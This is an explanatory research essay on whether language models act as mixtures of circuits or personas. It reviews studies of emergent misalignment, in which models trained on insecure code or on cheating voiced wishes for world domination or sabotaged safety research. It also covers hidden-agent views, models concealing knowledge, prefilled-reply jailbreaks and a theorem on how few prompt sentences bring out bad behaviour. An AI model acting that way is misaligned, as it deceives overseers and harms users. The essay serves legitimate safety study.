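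Memorization can be partly separated from general ability in language models. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models did not need for a benchmark. The models then reproduced far fewer training passages word for word, and their benchmark scores did not drop. Removing random heads sometimes suppressed more passages, but it raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10 to 147. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests a reason for this partial separation. A small "trigger" circuit may control when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is stored throughout the model.

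Memorization need not be a rival to a rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of English verbs, where "jump" becomes "jumped" by rule but "went" has to be memorized. A circuit for regular verbs and a circuit for exceptions would conflict over "go", but a model that has learned English needs no further information to resolve the conflict. The two circuits belong to one hypothesis about the past tense. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes the boundary between generalization and memorization as gradual.

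### Adding logits is not averaging probabilities

Even two separate circuits would not combine like the members of a mixture. A mixture averages its members' probabilities, whereas a network like the one Varma and colleagues constructed adds its circuits' logits. Suppose X and Y are the only possible answers to a new input, and one circuit adds 4 to the logit of X while the other adds 6 to the logit of Y. The network would give Y a probability of about 88%, but an equally weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions would give Y about 51%.

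| | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Network that adds the logits | Equal mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 98.2% | 0.2% | 11.9% | 49.2% |
| Probability of Y | 1.8% | 99.8% | 88.1% | 50.8% |

The mixture has a disagreement of 0.92 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If both circuits were in the conservative imitator's top set, it would query with probability 0.98. But the network's output looks like a fairly confident choice of Y. If the second circuit added 14 instead of 6, the network would give Y a probability of 99.995%, while the mixture would still give X 49%. A strong enough circuit can therefore hide any amount of disagreement, which may be why the growing rule didn't show in the addition network's outputs for so long.

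In a mixture, each member has a weight and a separate confidence in its answer on each input, but adding logits merges the two. A circuit has only the size of its logit, so a logit of 4 could come from a strong circuit with low confidence in this answer or a weak one with high confidence. Someone who could isolate the two circuits' contributions could convert each into probabilities and see the conflict, but would still have to supply the weights.

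Treating the logits as a sum of contributions from each circuit is a simplification. Circuits that feed into each other, as in BERT, do not contribute to the logits separately, so there may be no individual contributions to isolate.

### A mixture that predicts a network's outputs

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a single network can behave like a mixture, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on three kinds of task that require learning from a prompt, which some researchers regard as implicit Bayesian inference. The tasks were predicting the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws, inferring a linear relationship from pairs of numbers, and labelling an item using labelled examples. Each network trained on a fixed set of tasks, such as particular urns, which the researchers drew at random from a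 wider range.

Each kind of task has two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor considers only the urns from training, while the generalizing predictor considers every possible urn. Suppose one training urn was 90% red balls and the other was 10% red, and a prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on the 90% urn and gives a probability of 0.89 that the next ball is red. The generalizing predictor, which starts with equal weight on every proportion of red balls, gives 0.67.

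Wurgaft and colleagues then modelled the network's output as a weighted average of these probabilities:

prediction = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

The weight p depends on how long the network has trained and on how many tasks it has seen. With N for the number of training steps:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = γ × N^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated from the size of the compressed code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, the extra complexity outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network generalizes. Later the advantage in loss outweighs the complexity, and the network memorizes. This is the reverse of grokking, in which memorization comes first. Only γ, a and an exponent in ΔK have to be fitted to the network's predictions.

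The fit was very good, including for training lengths and task counts not used in the fitting. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the fit across 72 sets of conditions, varying network width, prompt length and problem dimension.

| Task | Measure of fit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement with the network's predictions | 0.92 |
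| Balls and urns | Rank correlation with the network's predictions | 0.97 |

The model also predicted that the time until memorization becomes dominant would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and training runs largely matched this prediction. Wider networks memorized more, as if complexity were penalized less in them.

For these tasks, a researcher can run both predictors on any prompt and calculate a weight for each, which isn't possible from an output distribution alone. But Wurgaft and colleagues could write the predictors only because they had designed the tasks, and nobody can yet write them for a language model's whole training text. Their study also left open how the network weighs the two solutions internally. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines the circuits in a similar setting and attributes the outcome to a race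 between circuits that form at different speeds, with the network's capacity as a second limit. Such a race could produce outputs that fit a mixture without any part of the network computing one.

A close fit is also weaker evidence for averaging probabilities than it seems. For most combinations of training length and number of tasks, one predictor has nearly all the weight, so averaging probabilities and averaging logits give nearly the same result. The difference can be small even at equal weights. In the urn example, averaging the probabilities gives red a probability of 0.78, and averaging the logits gives 0.80.

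Another limitation is that the weight p does not depend on the prompt. Suppose p is 0.99, and a prompt from a new urn shows ten red and ten blue balls. The generalizing predictor assigns this sequence about 7,400 times the probability that the memorizing predictor does, so Bayes' rule would reduce the memorizing predictor's weight to about 1%. In the fitted formula it stays at 99%. This hardly matters for prompts from the training urns, on which Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula. They leave unfamiliar prompts to future work, but a query rule is needed for those prompts because a familiar rule stops working on them.

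### Finding the circuits before the disputed input

A query rule needs the rival circuits to be identified before an input arrives on which they give different answers. Restricted and excluded loss cannot do this, because Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies of the finished network to calculate either measure for an earlier one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that measures of this kind typically depend on such hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also measured how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which takes less hindsight because the frequencies need not be specified. But this measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the network's answers were already changing.

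The standard methods for finding circuits in language models start from examples of a known task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, pairs each input with a slightly altered one that has a different answer, traces which components matter, and keeps those that recur across inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure averages over all the examples and returns a single circuit, so it cannot reveal that a model handles some of them differently. Dividing a task into subtasks does not settle which circuit is the real one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, and no two had identical circuits.

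*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that training discourages unrelated circuits in the same layer from interacting, since interference would cause wrong answers. This gives a theoretical reason to hope that circuits with different jobs, such as locating the Eiffel Tower and adding months, can be separated cleanly. Rival hypotheses have the same job and respond to the same inputs, so the argument doesn't show that they can be separated.

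Two of the methods above work without the disputed input. The logit lens can be used on any new input, and a mismatch between an intermediate layer's answer and the final one could trigger a query. But in Du and colleagues' addition model, the correct digit appeared at layer 2 for only half of the corrupted examples, and intermediate answers also change from layer to layer in ordinary computation. Pruning with different random seeds is more promising. Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks matched the model on ordinary examples but differed from one another on a kind of sentence that had not been used to guide the pruning.

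The pruned subnetworks still have no mixture weights that reflect evidence, and some of their disagreement comes from damage caused by pruning, since none of the heavily pruned ones generalized as well as the full model. Pruning also finds only circuits that the network still contains. In the addition network, cleanup of the memorizing circuit was over by epoch 14,000, so a search at the end of training, at epoch 40,000, would probably have found only the generalizing circuit.

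## Are language models mixtures of personas?

A few words in a prompt can elicit a persona, whereas rival circuits are hard to isolate before an input arrives on which they differ. Language models learn from text by many people who disagree with one another, and inferring who is writing helps a model predict how a passage continues. One influential account therefore treats a model's predictive distribution as a weighted average over possible writers, with weights set by the prompt.

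### Guessing the writer

Write wᵢ for the weight of persona i and Pᵢ for the probabilities it gives to text. The model's distribution is then:

P(text) = the sum over all personas i of wᵢ × Pᵢ(text)

Each new sentence in the prompt updates the personas' weights in the mixture by Bayes' rule, raising the weight of each persona that was more likely than average to write that sentence.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first.

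Suppose the prompt leaves open who Pat is, and the model gives weight 0.2 to Pat being a physicist and 0.8 to Pat being a newcomer. Pat then says that there is no drag once the air is gone. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Physicist | Newcomer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the remark | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Probability of making the remark | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0068 |
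| Weight after the remark | 0.88 | 0.12 | |
| Probability of predicting "same rate" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.27 before, 0.85 after |

One telling sentence raises the probability of "same rate" from 27% to 85%, although the network's parameters have not changed.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 documents of ten tokens each, without labelling the authors. Of the documents the trained network wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

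An ideal Bayesian reader would do about as well. Suppose the two sets are the same size and share no propositions, and each token states one proposition. After five tokens, the reader correctly identifies every A-type and B-type author. An O-type author draws all five propositions from one set in 1 of 16 documents, and the reader then guesses wrong. The average accuracy is 98%, so the network's state seems to have held nearly all the available information about the author.

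Andreas could also make the network write as one type of author. He set its initial state to the average state from A-type documents, and it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time. This was a favourable case, because the encyclopedia had only three kinds of author and each had a fixed list of beliefs. Andreas concludes that such a network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since its training documents contradict one another, but can imitate authors whose beliefs are coherent.

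### Characters without commitment

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops a vocabulary that the writer janus proposed in 2022. In this vocabulary, a language model together with the procedure that samples text from it is a simulator, and the characters that appear in the text are simulacra. The simulator has no goals of its own, although a character may act as if it had some. A chatbot built on such a model starts with a distribution over characters that fit the conversation, rather than a single character, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

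"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot does not choose an object at the start, and each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits every answer. Each object is a hypothesis in the mixture, and each answer rules some out.

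Regenerating the chatbot's answer in the game of 20 questions shows that it had not settled on an object, but like any repeated sampling from one model, this measures only the variance of its outputs. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its simulacra explicitly. They also note that having the chatbot record an object in a hidden monologue before the game starts is an easy way to make it commit.

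### Base models and assistants

The argument that language models are mixtures of personas concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers usually then post-train a model to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. Researchers disagree about how much of the mixture remains afterwards.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that post-training largely destroys a language model's mixture of personas. They express the distribution of human text as an average over the writer's hidden states, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. A model that minimises its prediction error on a representative sample of human text approaches this average. Post-training instead rewards one consistent voice, so the assistant's personality hardly depends on the conversation any more.

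One study compared seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models wrote the next human turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. If a model matches the human distribution, human text should be about as predictable under the model as its own samples are. The base models came close to this. Under the post-trained models, their own text was very predictable and human text much less so.

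This is good evidence that post-training narrows a model's distribution, but weaker evidence that the base model's distribution consists of personas, because any predictor that matched human text would pass the same test, however it computed its probabilities.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think that more of the mixture remains after post-training. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On their account, pre-training (the text-prediction stage) teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and traits that predicted the trained response gain weight. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, which a conversation can shift further.

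Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from how AI assistants talk. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. That goal is a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. Such behaviour shows the influence of human text, but a model could pick up these phrases without simulating a whole character.

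### From insecure code to world domination

Better evidence comes from training on narrow tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to respond to simple coding requests with insecure code. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. In a related experiment, they trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance claiming that the United States has 38 states.

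Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer paper, reports a similar case. When the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training prevented these other behaviors.

Marks and colleagues explain these results as updates about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than other people to be malicious, so training on such code increases the malicious persona's weight in the mixture, which affects unrelated conversations. If the user has asked for insecure code, a well-meaning assistant would write it too, so the example has about the same probability under every persona and the mixture weights barely change.

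The explanation depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the Assistant is a mixture of a careful persona with weight 0.90, a careless one with weight 0.09 and a malicious one with weight 0.01. The careful persona inserts an unrequested vulnerability with probability 0.001, and the malicious one with probability 0.2. The effect of training on the malicious persona then depends on how often the careless persona inserts such a vulnerability.

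| Probability of a vulnerability from the careless assistant | Weight of "malicious" after one example | After ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.2% |

The persona account predicts emergent misalignment with the first row's numbers and a well-meaning but incompetent programmer with the last row's. It could therefore also have explained harmless, sloppy models if the experiment had produced them. Defenders can reply that ordinary carelessness rarely produces the flaws in the training examples, and that the archaic bird names are much harder to explain without a shift in who seems to be speaking. Both points have some force, but predictions made before an experiment would support the account better than explanations made afterwards.

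Bayes' rule would also drive the mixture weights to near certainty within a few dozen examples in the first row, and real training sets are far larger. But the fine-tuned models misbehave in only some of their answers. This does not refute the account, since a malicious character might hide its malice most of the time, but it suggests that gradient descent only loosely resembles Bayesian updating.

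Researchers can also change the Assistant's behaviour without training the model on examples of the new behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses facts about a character to predict how that character would act, as it does for characters in ordinary text.

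### Directions for character traits

If personas are more than a way of describing outputs, something inside the network should correspond to them. In an early example that Andreas discusses, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Although the network was trained without star ratings, the unit predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at an extreme value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

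In larger models, researchers look for directions, which are patterns across many internal values. Adding a multiple of such a pattern to a model's internal state is called steering. Marks and colleagues describe several results of this kind:

- Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI examined versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in these versions, and steering with it could strengthen or suppress the misbehaviour. In the pre-training text, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.
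- Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors" for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and further training could both move a model along the same vectors.
- Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professional people. Steering the other way seemed to make models forget that they were AI assistants, and emotional conversations could also cause a drift in that direction. The same axis exists in the base models.

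The toxic persona feature is the most useful of these for the mixture account because it connects a change during fine-tuning to a type of character the model had already learned from text. The insecure-code result alone does not establish that connection. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later, so current methods may overstate how much post-trained models reuse pre-trained features.

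Each of these directions sets a single trait, so none is a full persona. Steering at a fixed strength does give a complete prediction rule, since the steered network assigns a probability to every continuation. But each strength gives a different rule, and the method doesn't determine which strengths count as members of a mixture or how much weight each should have.

### Is there anyone behind the characters?

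Marks and colleagues call one rival view the "shoggoth", after an alien creature wearing a mask. On this view, the network itself has goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. Networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without characters to imitate, since randomly initialised networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone. Heavier post-training might produce similar behaviour in a language model.

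An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives this view some support. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant a simple question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was completing the user's words. Across 50 variants, which paired five liked tasks with five disliked ones and swapped the sides of the coin, it systematically favoured the outcome it preferred. The base model gave each side a probability of about 50%.

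So post-training had changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own lines, which we would not expect from a pure mixture of characters. A hidden agent is one possible explanation, but the Assistant's traits may instead have leaked into the other characters, or the model may have learned to tell stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Other evidence counts against the shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a field in a programming notebook and continued the file. Shanahan and colleagues reject the idea of any agent behind the mask, but their argument is about base models, so it does not settle what post-training adds.

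Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism chooses which persona answers. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it may learn to answer as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither persona lies, but the model conceals what it could have said as Alice. In the imitation theorems, "Alice, except on the Olympics" counts as one policy that covers every input, so testing Alice and Bob separately would miss it.

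Another view is that post-training reshapes a single character instead of choosing among many. The best argument for this is that Bayes' rule can only redistribute weight among existing hypotheses. No character in the pre-training text knew the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, so the Assistant had to learn it. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can add skills like this and regard them as facts about the same enacted character. They also report that some internal features exist only in post-trained models, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. If the single-character view were right, an assistant would contain only one hypothesis, and there would be no disagreement to measure. The drift that Lu and colleagues observed in emotional conversations suggests that the model can still enact other characters.

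Any output distribution can be written as a weighted average in many ways, and the components can always be called personas, so a sceptic can accept every experiment and still deny that the mixture formula explains anything. The formula makes predictions only if the components are stable characters that behave consistently across many topics. Andreas's classifier and the toxic persona feature support the claim that they are, because researchers found the relevant variable inside the network and changed the output by altering it. These findings do not show that the network multiplies weights by likelihoods.

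Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure how complete the account is and whether it will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training. Marks and colleagues had the informal impression that the account became no less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. The studies they cite give mixed evidence on how much post-training teaches. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, while in another, small models seemed to acquire chess skills from scratch.

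### Hypotheses about a person

Of all the candidates, personas are the closest in kind to the conservative imitator's hypotheses. Those hypotheses are policies that might be the demonstrator's, and a persona is a guess about who produced the text so far. If a base model's prompt consists of a trusted person's past decisions, the personas that still fit are different accounts of how that person decides. Under the persona account, new decisions in the prompt should also change how much weight each persona gets, whereas observations do not reweight dropout subnetworks.

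The match fails when the question is about the world. In the example with Pat, the physicist and the newcomer disagree by 0.41 bits before the remark that reveals which one Pat is. If both were in the top set and these were the only two answers, the imitator would query with probability 0.85. But GPT-3 already had the physics, since after writing the newcomer's prediction it added that the prediction was wrong and explained why. A query would show whether Pat is the physicist or the newcomer, but it would not teach the model anything about gravity.

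Personas can also agree because their shared network has not learned the right answer. Marks and colleagues compare some mistakes by assistants to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50 °C because the author believes it. Every character by that author might make the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it. Personas share the network's errors, much as adapters share those of their base model.

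Researchers can run personas separately on one input by prompting or steering, but only the personas they think to look for. A short description also fits many people. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs given the same few traits can invent incompatible details, and they recommend using a long life story to specify the character. Prompting works less well on assistants, because the uniform voice that Lu and colleagues trace to the Assistant Axis persists even when the prompt assigns a persona.

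Researchers can't read the weights directly from a model's output, but they could estimate them by measuring how probable a conversation is under each persona's prompt, multiplying by a prior weight and rescaling. They could then check whether the weighted average of the personas' predictions matches the model's prediction without any persona prompt. A match across many conversations would be evidence for the mixture formula, but Falck and colleagues found departures from Bayesian updating, which give some reason to expect a poor match. Even correct weights would reflect how many people in the training text would write like each persona, so the newcomer's 0.8 is not the probability that the newcomer is right.

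A trustworthy persona probably exists in most models, since the training text includes many honest people. An ideal assistant may be rarer. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off, and they suggest adding stories about AI systems with such traits to the training data. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the share of text about well-behaved AI in pre-training made the assistant behave better. Adding such text should raise the weight of a good persona, but it doesn't give designers the lower bound on that weight that they need to choose α. The range of characters would also keep the imitator querying, because with a very small α, the top set would probably include a character who refuses the proposed action, almost whatever it is.

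Designers can detect disagreement between personas before the system acts, but only if they compare the personas before the model writes its first word. Suppose an honest persona with weight 0.9 would begin its answer to a harmful request with "No", and a deceptive one with weight 0.1 would begin with "Sure". One time in ten, the model samples "Sure", and Bayes' rule then gives the deceptive persona a weight of 1 because of the model's own random choice. Users exploit this by writing the start of a compliant reply for the model, after which refusing would be out of character. The conservative imitator avoids the problem by updating only on actions that the demonstrator chose.

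## What do persona mixtures imply about eliciting rare behaviours?

If a language model averages over personas, each sentence of a conversation changes their weights. A persona that starts with almost no weight could come to dominate if the conversation contains enough text that this persona is much more likely to write than the others are. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about how much text this takes.

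### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. The framework then splits the model's distribution over text into two parts:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. This α is unrelated to the threshold α that determines the conservative imitator's top set. In this picture, training a model to behave well lowers α but may not bring it to zero.

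The theorem needs two conditions:

- P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. Its score is never above γ, a negative number, whatever text comes first.
- P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊. On text that P₋ writes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its next sentence from P₊'s is more than β on average, however long the text already is.

By Theorem 1, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The prompt needs this many sentences:

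(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The logarithms are natural. From experiments on Llama models and two behaviours, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log 1/α = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the prompt length is (18 + 2.3 + 1.4) ÷ 5, or about 4.3 sentences. Here α is about 1 in 66 million, so four or five sentences could bring out a component that the unprompted model almost never shows.

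Making the component rarer increases the required prompt length very slowly. With β at 5, developers would have to make α another 148 times smaller for each extra sentence. To raise the required length to 100 sentences, they would have to reduce α to around 10⁻²¹⁶.

### How the weight shifts

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are the original odds, α ÷ (1 − α), multiplied by the likelihood ratio P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt). The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of one term per sentence. For text sampled from P₋, each sentence adds more than β on average, so k sentences add more than βk on average. Some text must have a log ratio at least as high as this average, and that text serves as the prompt.

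The remaining step connects weights to behaviour. Wolf and colleagues prove that after a prompt, the model's score differs from P₋'s score by at most

2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(prompt)/P₋(prompt)

If P₊(prompt)/P₋(prompt) is below αε/4, the difference is below ε. Reaching that ratio takes (1/β) × log(4/(αε)) sentences, which is the formula above.

Suppose α is e⁻¹⁸ and every sentence adds exactly 5 to the log ratio.

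| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

The weight multiplies by nearly the same factor at each of the first three steps, but almost all of the change in behaviour happens between the third and fifth sentences. A tester who tried only two-sentence prompts would see a well-behaved model.

Three common safeguards lengthen the prompt needed to elicit the behaviour, but the result still holds. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before every conversation, raises the required length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's early replies are probably well behaved and count as evidence for P₊, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. A developer can sample n replies and show only the best one, which adds (log n)/β sentences to the required length.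 With 100 replies and β at 5, that is less than one sentence.

### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the real components from a general distribution, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the bad side of a trait they call agreeableness. The copy stood in for P₋ and the unmodified chat model for P₊. The divergence between the two stayed at about 20 or more per sentence, which gives β ≈ 20.

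They then gave the chat model increasingly long passages written by the stand-in and measured how far its predictions were from the stand-in's. The distance shrank, and a straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave (log 1/α)/β ≈ 3. The share of well-behaved replies fell sharply when the passages were about three sentences long. The model's default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

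The experiment fits the theory but is weak evidence for a mixture, because any model that continues a text in the same style would drift towards the stand-in, however it computes its predictions.

The fitted numbers also don't suit a two-part mixture well. P is never smaller than αP₋, so the divergences of P₋ from P over successive sentences add up to at most log 1/α. A line that falls from 18 to zero over three sentences gives divergences of 18, 12 and 6, which total 36, twice the limit if the starting height is read as log 1/α. Wolf and colleagues warn that the values are approximate, since they fitted the line to an upper bound and used stand-ins.

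Another puzzle is that both measurements in the main text compare the stand-in with the unmodified chat model, yet the distance held steady when the chat model represented P₊ and shrank when it represented the whole mixture. The set-ups must differ in some way, and until it is clear how, β ≈ 20 describes two particular networks better than two components of a single network.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The estimate of β for the pretrained model was about a fifth of the estimate for the model with this training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. The first change lengthens the prompt needed to elicit the behaviour, and the second shortens it. For instance, if log 1/α rose from 10 to 18 while β rose from 1 to 5, the required length would fall from 13.7 sentences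 to 4.3. They leave the conjecture open, and the estimates behind it share the problems above.

### Which rare behaviours does the theorem cover?

Any distribution can be split into two parts, one worse than the other, so the split alone doesn't show that a prompt can make a model behave worse. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, regardless of what came before. Let P₋ be the model's distribution over texts that open with a harmful sentence, so its weight α is one in a million. A prompt that opens with such a sentence gives P₋ all the weight. But from the second sentence on, P₋ is identical to the original model, and each sentence again has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The theorem doesn't apply because P₋ does not behave badly after every prompt, and no prompt makes this model any worse.

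In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues state the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". One of those limits is that the rare behaviour must belong to a component that keeps behaving badly, as a character who is rude in every conversation would. A malicious character that hides its malice most of the time does not meet this condition.

A behaviour tied to one rare trigger fails both conditions. For example, a policy that acts honestly unless the prompt contains a particular code word scores well after any prompt without the word, so no negative γ covers all prompts. An honest policy would also give the same probabilities to every text without the word, so the divergence between the two policies on such text is zero. Wolf and colleagues show that the divergence condition can be relaxed to let the divergence shrink gradually as the text gets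 longer, but this doesn't help when the divergence is zero from the start.

Redefining P₋ as all texts that open with the code word doesn't help a tester find that word. If the bad behaviour lasts once triggered, this P₋ does behave badly after every prompt it could generate, but the prompt that the theorem then provides is the code word itself. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a hidden behaviour would surface within a few sentences, or that a model that stays well behaved for a few sentences has nothing hidden.

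Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the next sentence the model writes, and it assumes that each sentence has a true score.

### What clean samples rule out

Evaluators can also measure rare behaviour directly, without assuming that the model is a mixture. If each sample shows a behaviour with probability p, then n independent samples are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n clean samples. For ten thousand clean samples, the limit is about 0.0003, so a service that answered a million similar queries a day could still produce up to about 300 failures daily.

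The limit holds only for inputs like the ones sampled. It also depends on the number of samples, and many safety evaluations take only one per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. They first took a single answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

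| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, small errors by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is usually lower, at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model, but the rate could differ between models.

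Sampling 10,000 answers per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

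Ordinary rephrasings of a request, with no intent to get around the model's training, could shift the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. An evaluator who measured only the original wording would have called the request safe. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues caution that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

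### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Angell and colleagues fix the query and let the answer vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead vary the input and have the model always give its most probable output. They call the problem of estimating how often a rare output occurs low-probability estimation. When an output is much rarer than 1/n, n samples almost always contain no examples of it, whether its true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

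Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of random Python tokens. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. They kept tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

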